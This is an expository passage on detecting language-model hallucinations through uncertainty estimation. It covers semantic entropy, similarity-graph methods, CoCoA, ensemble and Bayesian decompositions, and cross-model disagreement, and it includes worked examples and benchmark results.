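A model that has not learned a fact often gives a different answer each time it is asked. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and incorrectly answer KRAS G12D on the next. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call wrong answers that vary arbitrarily "confabulations". A program can look for them by sampling several answers and checking how far they agree. This method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with services that hide token probabilities, but the model has to answer every question several times.

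### Counting votes

Suppose a user asks a model ten times who commanded Parliament's New Model Army at the Battle of Naseby in 1645, and the model words its answer differently each time.

| Commander named | Answers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfax (right) | "Sir Thomas Fairfax", "Thomas Fairfax", "Fairfax", "General Fairfax", "It was Fairfax", "Fairfax led it" | 6 |
| Cromwell | "Oliver Cromwell", "Cromwell", "It was Cromwell" | 3 |
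| Manchester | "The Earl of Manchester" | 1 |

The simplest estimate of confidence in the most common answer is the share of sampled answers that agree with it, here 0.6. This estimate comes from self-consistency, a method for raising accuracy. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as sampling several chains of reasoning and returning the most common final answer.

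A program can easily count votes when the answers are numbers or option letters, but longer answers rarely match word for word. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies written by GPT-3, compares one main response with several sampled ones. The more the samples contradict the main response, the higher its uncertainty. One version uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that labels whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. If the main response names Fairfax and the samples are the ten in the table, four of them contradict it, so the score is about 0.4. Another version uses BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their numerical representations. Lexical similarity is cruder and only measures how many words the answers share.

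The share of votes doesn't depend on how the other answers are distributed. It is 0.6 whether the remaining four answers all name Cromwell or name four different people, but the entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second. This section uses natural logarithms unless it says otherwise.

### Entropy over wordings and over meanings

If every wording counts as a separate outcome, each of the ten answers about Naseby has a probability of 0.1, and their entropy is

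ln 10 = 2.30,

the highest value that ten samples can give. It would also be 2.30 if all ten answers named Fairfax in different words, or if they named ten different commanders. The number therefore reveals nothing about whether the model knows the answer.

Semantic entropy counts meanings instead. The three meanings have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90.

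This number would be zero if all ten answers named Fairfax, and 2.30 if they named ten different commanders.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at a temperature of 1, leaving out the least likely tokens.
2. Compare each new answer with the first answer in an existing group. Test whether the new answer entails, or logically implies, the old one, and whether the old one entails the new one.
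3. If both are true, put the new answer in that group. Otherwise try the next group, and start a new one if none fits.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and divide by the total for all groups. If the service hides token probabilities, use each group's share of the samples.
5. Compute the entropy of the resulting distribution.

The test has to work in both directions because a precise answer can imply a vague one without meaning the same thing. "Sir Thomas Fairfax" implies "an English general", but not the reverse. The test also has to include the question, because the word "Fairfax" alone isn't a claim that can imply anything.

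In step 4, Farquhar and colleagues use the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so that long answers don't count for less. They admit that this correction has little theoretical justification. Discrete semantic entropy, which counts samples instead, doesn't need the correction and performed about as well in their tests.

The quality of the result depends on the entailment test. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for most of their experiments because its judgements agreed well with people's. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from their research group, OATML, describes a typical mistake. The program grouped "brain" with "central nervous system" as answers to which part of the body encephalitis inflames, although only "brain" is right. Small errors can also make groups inconsistent. If answer A matches B and B matches C, a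 program that compares C only with B may put A and C in the same group even though they differ.

### The 2024 experiments

Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues tested it much more widely in a 2024 *Nature* paper, which made it the standard method of its kind. They used five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, Google searches, and arithmetic word problems. Six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, answered 400 questions from each set in full sentences, giving 30 combinations of question set and model. For each question, the model also gave one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4 marked this answer by comparing it with a reference. The table shows how well each estimate predicted these marks, averaged over the 30 combinations.

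| Estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with other sampled answers and marked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the hidden state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The classifier got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might catch up in more capable models.

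They also argue that confabulations must be a main cause of errors. The hidden-state classifier could in principle detect other kinds of mistake too, such as errors learned from the training data, yet it did worse than comparing the meanings of sampled answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the classifier learned from just 400 marked answers per dataset and may simply have been weak.

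The design also favoured semantic entropy in one respect. Several of the datasets include a passage containing the answer, but Farquhar and colleagues left these passages out because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. The models therefore had to answer from memory, and a model that can't recall the answer is especially likely to confabulate.

The grouping can wrongly separate correct answers that differ only in precision. In one of their examples, a model was right about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, but some samples gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. The precise date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the date, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a probable confabulation. If one answer in three gives only the year, the semantic entropy is 0.64, even though all the answers are correct.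 The entropy over wordings caused no false alarm here because most of the samples were identical.

### Claims in biographies

Two paragraphs about the same person rarely make the same claims, so sampled paragraphs would vary even if the model knew every fact. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but aren't widely covered elsewhere, and then had it split the biographies into 150 claims. The researchers found 45 of the claims to be false.

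For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times without seeing the claim. The program computed the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim together, then averaged it over the six questions. For example, if a biography gave the wrong birthplace, one question might ask where the person was born, and the new answers would probably name different towns.

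This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True). However, when a system discarded more than the most suspicious 20% of claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True). The weakest step was writing the questions, which sometimes missed the point of a claim. The test was also small, and the method takes a lot of computation. Six questions with three answers each require 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a biography with seven claims.

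### Newer models and broader benchmarks

Semantic entropy has usually scored lower since then. In Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet benchmark, it ranked answers less accurately than several simpler estimates did. The table gives the AUROC averaged over eight question-answering datasets, with five samples per question.

| Estimate | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
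| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI version | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The gap was larger on mathematics, where semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.62 and lexical similarity between 0.69 and 0.82. This is probably because those answers contain whole chains of reasoning. Two correct solutions that use different steps may not entail each other, so nearly every sample ends up in its own group.

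The choice of questions seems to explain part of the decline. OpenHalDet includes multiple-choice questions and questions that come with the relevant passage. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tested semantic entropy on three of the datasets from the 2024 experiments, using Mistral 7B, LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It scored between 0.66 and 0.78, closer to the original 0.79. They also found that on one dataset, LLaMA 3 gave identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its wrong answers, so comparing samples cannot detect those errors.

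Their remedy was to fine-tune the models on several wordings of each right answer. They hoped that a model trained to vary its wording would also vary its claims when unsure. For Qwen2.5 on trivia, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to as much as 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning, with one answer per question, raised it to 0.80, so most of the gain did not come from the added variety.

The results are weaker still on recent commercial models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, on up to seven datasets, including summaries of financial texts and amounts on handwritten cheques. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62. When a model was wrong, its samples often all fell into one group, which makes semantic entropy zero. This happened for 39% of the wrong answers to ambiguous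 questions and 99% of the wrong financial summaries.

Part of that failure probably comes from the grouping. Pawar and colleagues used an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, without testing entailment. Two summaries that differ in one figure have almost the same embedding, so they can be grouped together even though they contradict each other. A strict entailment test might have separated some of these summaries. It would not help when a model repeats the same misconception every time, as often happens on TruthfulQA, where *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58.

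### Keeping degrees of similarity

Sorting answers into groups forces a yes-or-no decision about whether pairs such as "1998" and "1 October 1998" mean the same thing. Several later methods instead measure how similar the answers are. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes their common structure. The program samples M answers, computes a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair, and reduces the resulting M × M table to one number. The table can be drawn as a graph in which each answer is a point and thicker lines join more similar pairs.

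The degree-matrix score is one minus the average similarity:

U = 1 − (1/M²) Σ gᵢⱼ,

where gᵢⱼ is the similarity of answers i and j and the sum covers all pairs, including each answer with itself. If every similarity is 0 or 1, this is the chance that two answers drawn at random (with replacement) differ in meaning. For the answers about Naseby it is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.54.

In the BSkyB example, two of the three answers give the full date and one gives only the year. The date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the date, so their similarity can be set at 0.5. The similarities add up to 7 out of a possible 9, so U is 1 − 7/9, or about 0.22. If the program had treated the year as a different answer, U would have been 0.44. A related score, the sum of the graph Laplacian's eigenvalues, gives a smoothed count of the number of meanings, which can fall between whole numbers.

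Kernel language entropy carries the same idea over to entropy. According to *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), it builds a graph whose lines count how many directions of entailment hold, turns this into a matrix called a kernel, and computes the matrix's von Neumann entropy:

−Σ λₖ ln λₖ,

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues, scaled to add up to one. In the simplest version, the kernel is just the table of similarities. For the three BSkyB answers, the eigenvalues are 0.79, 0.21 and 0, which gives an entropy of 0.52. With all-or-nothing similarities they would be 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the result would be 0.64, the same as the discrete semantic entropy.

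Pawar and colleagues used this simplest version with the same embeddings that had failed when used to group answers. With GPT-5.4, it raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on cheques, so small differences between embeddings contained information that the grouping had discarded. With GPT-4.1-mini, however, it scored only 0.47 and 0.58 on the same datasets, so graded similarity does not reliably fix the method.

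Another variant, semantic nearest neighbour entropy, also avoids fixed groups and uses the similarities between pairs of answers. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes it as a proven generalisation of semantic entropy.

### Scoring the answer that the user sees

Semantic entropy gives one value for the whole question. In the Naseby example it is 0.90 whether the system shows the user "Fairfax" or "The Earl of Manchester", although six samples gave the first answer and only one gave the second. Semantic density, a method from 2024, scores each answer separately. It averages the similarity between that answer and all the samples, giving more weight to samples with a higher probability. If all samples have equal weight and similarity is either 0 or 1, Fairfax gets 0.6 and Manchester gets 0.1.

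Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, add the model's own probability for the answer. Their score for an answer y is a product:

U(y) = u(y) × (1/M) Σ (1 − g(y, yᵢ)).

The first factor, u(y), comes from the token probabilities of y, for example the average of −ln p over its tokens. The second is the average dissimilarity between y and the M samples. If the tokens of "Fairfax" have a geometric mean probability of 0.8 and those of "The Earl of Manchester" 0.4, then u(y) is 0.22 for Fairfax and 0.92 for Manchester. Their average dissimilarities are 0.4 and 0.9, so their scores are 0.22 × 0.4 = 0.09 and 0.92 × 0.9 = 0.82.

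Vashurin and colleagues designed the score this way because combining the probabilities of many samples had often worked worse than using the probability of a single answer. They give two reasons: models can assign very different probabilities to answers with the same meaning, which makes sums over a group of such answers unstable, and an average over all the samples includes answers the user will never see.

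If every sample agrees with the answer, the second factor is zero, which makes the product zero however unlikely the tokens were. A graded measure of similarity reduces this problem because it is rarely exactly 1, but doesn't remove it. Adding the two factors would avoid the problem, but Vashurin and colleagues found that the product predicted quality better.

The methods were compared using LM-Polygraph, a software library that implements many uncertainty estimates under the same conditions. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. SAR ("shifting attention to relevance") adds up probabilities weighted by similarity in meaning.

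| Estimate | Answers needed | Question answering | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Degree matrix | Several | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| SAR | Several | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Perplexity | One | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| CoCoA with perplexity | Several | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

Perplexity beat semantic entropy on all three tasks for all three models tested. Combining perplexity with the comparison of samples did better than perplexity alone in eight of the nine cases, though usually by only a few hundredths. All three were base models, whose token probabilities tend to be better calibrated than those of assistants. This explains at most part of perplexity's lead over semantic entropy, because perplexity also led in OpenHalDet, which used post-trained models.

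Pawar and colleagues found a similar order with newer models. On GPT-5.4, a version of CoCoA scored above standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets, with AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.77. A classifier trained on features of both the meanings and the token probabilities led or tied most often, in 11 of 26 combinations of model and dataset. CoCoA led or tied in 7, and estimates based on meaning alone in 1. Each dataset had at most 200 questions and the confidence intervals of the top methods overlap, so their order is uncertain. The classifier also has to be trained on marked answers from the same kind of task.

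### Meanings that the samples miss

A few samples may not include every answer the model could give. If the model names the Earl of Manchester 10% of the time, the probability that none of five samples names him is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That probability falls to 35% with ten samples and 12% with twenty.

Dividing by the total probability of the observed groups can hide how much probability lies on answers that were not sampled. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked whose coronation William Walton's march "Crown Imperial" was written for. In the first case, the sampled answers have a total probability of 0.8, including 0.5 for George VI. In the second, each of these probabilities is half as large, so 60% of the model's probability lies on answers that were not sampled. After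 the division, both cases have the same distribution over meanings and the same semantic entropy, 1.55 bits.

Their method keeps the missing probability and assigns it to the set of all possible answers, including those already observed. It also treats "Queen Elizabeth II" as a more precise version of "Queen Elizabeth" rather than as a competing answer. The uncertainty is then 1.83 bits in the first case and 2.20 in the second. The method beat seven other estimates on short answers from ten models. It requires the true probability of every sampled answer, including the marker that ends it, so it can't run on text alone.

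Other corrections work from counts. One builds on Turing and Good's estimate of unseen outcomes. If N samples fall into K groups, n₁ of which contain a single answer, the estimated number of meanings is

K × N / (N − n₁).

For the Naseby answers, the formula gives 3 × 10 / 9, or 3.3, so the ten samples probably covered nearly all the meanings. If all N answers differ, the formula divides by zero, and a program needs another estimate. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, a correction that includes this formula barely changed the results. This is unsurprising, because the main problem there was samples that all fell into one group. When that happens, n₁ is zero and K is 1, so the formula also gives 1.

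### When exact matching is enough

Comparing meanings is unnecessary when there is only one way to write an answer. Arana and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts, made up of arithmetic problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions such as listing three colours in a given format. They extracted the final answer from each of five samples and computed the entropy of these answers directly.

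| Model | AUROC, answer entropy | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.793 | 0.766 |
| GPT-4o | 0.643 | 0.609 |

The scores match because the two estimates are almost the same here. For these tasks, Arana and colleagues also used exact match to group answers for semantic entropy, after converting variants such as "26" and "26.00" to a single form. The result suggests that counting is sufficient when a program can extract a number, a letter or a pass-or-fail result. It provides little evidence about answers written in sentences, for which comparing meanings scored 0.10 higher than comparing wordings in the 2024 experiments.

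### Number of samples, temperature and cost

Recommendations for the number of samples range from about five to ten. OATML considers five plenty. Pawar and colleagues tried 3 to 20 samples and found that ten gave the best average result on text, although the best number differed between datasets. When five answers are grouped by meaning, only seven combinations of group sizes are possible, so discrete semantic entropy has at most seven values and many questions tie. Ten answers allow 42 combinations. Even a coarse scale may be useful, because Arana and colleagues found that the most informative distinction was whether the five answers agreed completely.

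Scores from different numbers of samples are hard to compare. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides semantic entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which keeps it between 0 and 1 but does not make scores from different numbers of samples comparable. The ten answers about Naseby score 0.90 / 2.30, or 0.39. A hundred answers in the same proportions would score 0.90 / 4.61, or 0.19, although the model is just as uncertain. A threshold chosen for one number of samples should therefore not be reused for another.

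Evidence on the best temperature is mixed. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found that the details of sampling had fairly little effect on the method's performance. Pawar and colleagues found larger effects for their trained classifier. When the temperature increased from 0.5 to 1.2, its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on questions that require combining several facts, but fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on ambiguous questions.

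The estimates in a comparison should also use the same settings. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters chose option D with a token entropy of zero, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. A token with a probability above 0.999 would almost never change in five draws from the same distribution, so the two measurements must have used different distributions, perhaps because the temperatures or prompts differed. The example therefore doesn't establish the article's conclusion that sampling reveals doubt that token probabilities don't show.

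Both generating the answers and comparing them take computation. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so testing each pair in both directions would take 90 entailment tests. Comparing each answer only with the first member of each group takes far fewer. If the six Fairfax answers come first, then Cromwell's three and finally Manchester, 12 pairs are enough. OATML puts the total for semantic entropy at roughly ten times the computation of a single answer. The computation for kernel language entropy grows with the cube of the number of answers, compared with the square for semantic entropy.

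CoCoA also needs multiple samples, and *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it may take too much computation where a quick reply is essential. Perplexity needs only the answer the user sees, and a probe that predicts semantic entropy from the hidden state also avoids the extra samples. Li and colleagues found that the benefit of sampling repeated answers depended on the task. With Llama 3.2 3B, estimates that need little computation did about as well as comparing samples on ordinary questions, but comparing samples was more competitive on reasoning and computer code.

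## Ensembles and Bayesian approximations

Comparing repeated answers from one model reveals little when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At least 80% of the samples agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those. A second model might have answered differently, and that disagreement would have indicated a possible error.

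The theory behind this is older than language models. Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data about equally well, and they may disagree where the data leave a question open. Bayesian statistics gives each setting w a probability in light of the training data D and averages the predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral for a network with billions of weights. An ensemble replaces it with the average of a few members' predictions, and the methods differ mainly in how they produce the members.

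### Splitting the entropy

Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, start from the standard decomposition that Hou and colleagues later adapted to clarifications. Let p₁, …, p_M be the members' distributions over the answers and p̄ their average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I.

The left side is the total entropy. Malinin and Gales interpret the average entropy of the ensemble members as aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information I, which measures how much the members disagree, as epistemic uncertainty.

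Suppose two ensemble members each assign probabilities to the Parliamentarians and the Royalists having won the Battle of Winceby. A member that assigns 95% to one side and 5% to the other has an entropy of −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05), or about 0.199 nats.

| First member | Second member | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
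| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same total but different mutual information. In the last row, both members are wrongly confident that the Royalists won, so every number is low. An ensemble detects a confident error only if at least one member doesn't share it.

### From single labels to whole answers

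The sums are short when there are two possible labels, but for text they run over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, so a program has to estimate the terms from samples. To estimate the mutual information, it draws an answer y from member m, computes ln(pₘ(y) / p̄(y)), and averages over many draws from all the members.

That requires separate samples from every member. Malinin and Gales propose a measure that takes less computation, reverse mutual information. It averages ln(p̄(y) / pₘ(y)) over answers the system already generates from the combined model. For the second row of the table, it gives 0.830 instead of 0.495, and adding it to the average entropy does not give the total.

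The members' predictions can be averaged over whole answers or token by token, and the results differ. Suppose one member always answers "Thomas Fairfax" and the other always answers "Oliver Cromwell". Averaging whole answers gives each name a probability of 0.5. Averaging token by token gives "Thomas" 0.5, then averages both members' predictions for the next token. The second member never starts an answer with "Thomas", but given that start it may assign 0.8 to "Cromwell", because Thomas Cromwell was Henry VIII's minister. The first member assigns "Cromwell" 0, so the average is 0.4, and "Thomas Cromwell" ends up with a probability of 0.2 although neither member would ever give that answer. Only averaging whole answers fits the decomposition exactly, but token-by-token averaging produced slightly better translations in Malinin and Gales's tests.

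Differences in wording inflate mutual information, just as they inflate entropy. If one of two models always answers "the Royalists" and the other always answers "the Cavaliers", two names for the same side, mutual information reaches 0.693, the maximum for two models. *CoE* (2026) avoids this by grouping all the models' answers by meaning, then measuring how far each model's distribution over the groups diverges from the mean distribution.

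### Separately trained models

The most direct way to get ensemble members is to train the model repeatedly from different random starting weights, a method called deep ensembles. Malinin and Gales trained ten English-to-German translation models this way and tested whether the uncertainty estimates could distinguish ordinary English sentences from input the system was not built for. The table gives the AUROC for this test.

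| Unsuitable input | Total entropy | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| English with the words scrambled | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| German | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| French | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Scores below 0.5 mean that total entropy was usually lower for foreign text than for English. The models tended to copy foreign words straight to the output with high confidence, but their disagreement while doing so was large enough to show up in the other two measures.

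Total uncertainty, however, was better at finding poor translations of ordinary sentences, with a prediction rejection ratio of 0.46, compared with 0.29 for the best measure of disagreement. Disagreement seems to be better at recognising unfamiliar input than at predicting which answers are bad.

An ensemble of ten models takes ten times the training and about ten times the computation per answer. Pretraining a leading language model a second time just to estimate uncertainty is far too expensive. PolyPythias repeats pretraining only for models of up to 410 million parameters, so most of the evidence on deep ensembles comes from models that are small or old by today's standards.

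### Cheaper ways to vary one model

Several methods keep one pretrained model and vary a part of it.

| Method | What varies | Extra training | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Which units are switched off | None | One run per member |
| Ensemble of adapters | Small added matrices | One fine-tuning run per member | One run per member |
| Laplace approximation | Weights drawn around their trained values | A measurement after training | One run per draw |
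| Variational method | Weights drawn from a learned distribution | A second number to learn for each weight | One run per draw |

Dropout switches off random units during training to keep the network from relying too much on any of them. Leaving dropout on when the model answers gives a slightly different network each time. This method needs a model trained with dropout, which many recent language models were not. Malinin and Gales made their ensembles by retraining because earlier comparisons had found that it beat other ways of making them, while using far fewer members.

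The usual adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that fine-tuning changes only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A server can therefore run an ensemble by keeping one copy of the large model and swapping adapters. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) report in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that such ensembles improve calibration but still take a lot of computation.

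A Laplace approximation needs only one trained adapter. It treats the plausible weights as a bell curve around the trained values and calculates the curve's width from the curvature of the training loss. For a single weight with curvature h, the standard deviation is 1/√h. A weight that the data determine closely might have h = 100 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while one that hardly affects the loss might have h = 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The full calculation needs a curvature for every pair of weights. This is impractical for the whole network and takes a lot of computation even for an adapter, so programs use only some of the curvatures. Variational methods instead learn the widths during training. They minimize the average loss over random draws of the weights, plus a penalty for moving far from a distribution chosen beforehand.

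The weakness of all these methods is that the members share nearly everything they learned. Sellam and colleagues' BERT models, for example, agreed more often when they came from the same pretraining run. If pretraining wrongly taught a model that the Royalists won at Winceby, a set of adapters trained on other subjects will probably repeat the error. Hamidieh and colleagues object similarly to ensembles made by adding noise to one model, because the copies stay so similar that they disagree little even when all of them are wrong.

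### Conflict and ignorance

Even with good ensemble members, mutual information may be a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that such a measure should have and proves that mutual information lacks several of them.

If mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty, it should be highest when the learner knows nothing. For the coin whose chance of heads could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, the total entropy is 0.693 and the average entropy is 0.5, so the mutual information is only 0.193. For a coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the mutual information is 0.693, even though the learner has ruled out every bias in between and so arguably knows more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the candidate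 models more than ignorance.

The measure should also stay the same when all the members' predictions shift by the same amount, but mutual information can change. It is 0.005 when two members give an outcome probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, and 0.014 when they give it 0.05 and 0.15, although the gap between them is the same.

One can defend mutual information as a measure of something narrower than epistemic uncertainty, namely how much one observed outcome would reveal about which model is right. A single toss identifies the two-headed coin but reveals little about an unknown bias. Wimmer and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics. But for language models, this narrower quantity is often the wrong one to measure. If no member of an ensemble has any information about someone's birthday, well-calibrated members will all spread their probability evenly over the dates. The mutual information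 is then zero, and the decomposition classes the whole entropy of 5.9 nats as aleatoric, although a birth certificate would remove it.

Experiments on images and tabular data support the same conclusion. In three of four cases, the supposedly aleatoric part of the uncertainty fell as the training set grew, though the noise in the data had not changed. The split also depended on how the members were made. When Wimmer and colleagues showed random polygons to classifiers trained on rectangles, the Laplace approximation gave about five times as much total uncertainty as a deep ensemble. Almost all of the increase under the Laplace approximation was in mutual information, while the ensemble's increase was divided between both terms.

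Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keep the additive form but use the von Neumann entropy of the similarity table, as kernel language entropy does. They prove that the same split holds for any concave measure of spread. If two members each give one answer, with similarity s between them, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The disagreement is 0.693 for unrelated answers, as before, but only 0.325 for near-synonyms with a similarity of 0.8.

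Spectral uncertainty varies the clarification of the question, not the model, because its developers consider ensembles infeasible for large language models. Like Hou and colleagues, they therefore label the disagreement across clarifications aleatoric. With Microsoft's Phi-4, the method detected ambiguous questions from AmbigQA with an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.63 for clarification ensembling. With Llama 4 Maverick, the two methods scored nearly the same, 0.604 and 0.595. The total uncertainty score predicted wrong answers to TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.92 for Phi-4, against 0.89. The method can require up to 100 answers per question, ten for each of ten clarifications.

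This handles meaning better but doesn't answer Wimmer and colleagues' objection. When different answers have no similarity, the von Neumann entropy equals the ordinary entropy, so the two coins would get the same scores as before. Walha and colleagues also tested only the aleatoric term and the total, not the epistemic term by itself.

### Models from different companies

Dozens of companies have already paid to train language models, and a user can treat these as an ensemble. Data, architecture and post-training all vary, so the members are no longer samples from one training recipe. Hamidieh and colleagues compare them using only the text of their answers:

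- The uncertainty within the model is the degree-matrix score of its own answers.
- The total is one minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models.
- The uncertainty between models is the total minus the part within.

Suppose a model always names Cromwell as the commander at Naseby. Of four other models, two always name Fairfax, one Manchester and one Cromwell. The within-model part is 0, as semantic entropy would be, but the total is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, because only one of the four agrees with the model. Unlike mutual information, the between-model part can be negative. If a model names Fairfax 80% of the time and Cromwell 20%, and all the others always name Fairfax, the within-model part is 0.32 and the total is only 0.20. The between-model part is then −0.12, because the others give the model's usual answer more often than it does.

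Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five, so that the number of answers was equal. On every task, total uncertainty performed better on average than within-model uncertainty, raising AUROC by 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on translation from German. It also helped with larger models on short factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers that were most self-consistent, disagreement with other models was clearly higher for the wrong ones, so the method detected some confident errors.

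Uncertainty between models is a useful supplement to uncertainty within models, but a poor substitute for it. When used alone to decide which answers to withhold, it did worse than uncertainty within models on seven of the ten tasks. It worked best on tasks where the models mostly gave the same right answers but differed from one another when wrong. Summarization, where many different outputs can be good, was among the hard cases.

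A second model can also check an answer without writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) has the second model read the question and the first model's answer, and computes the perplexity of that answer in a single pass. If the first model confidently but wrongly dates America's entry into the Second World War to 1942, the second may assign "1942" a low probability. On MMLU, this method had an average AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The results varied a lot between pairs of models, all with at most 8 billion parameters. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-3-7B on MMLU, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.90. When it checked Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, its perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, lower than the 0.89 for Llama's own perplexity.

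Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested larger models. Qwen3-235B produced twelve candidate solutions per problem, and a panel of four models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved each problem independently. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, choosing the candidate that matched the panel's most common answer gave 17 right, compared with 11 for Qwen's own most common answer. Some of that gain comes from panel members that are better at mathematics than Qwen, but Liu also found a gain in accuracy when the members were matched for ability. In that comparison, agreement between samples of one model was better calibrated than agreement between panel members.

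### When models share their mistakes

These methods depend on models making different mistakes, and often they don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that disagreement between models becomes a less informative sign of uncertainty as models improve.

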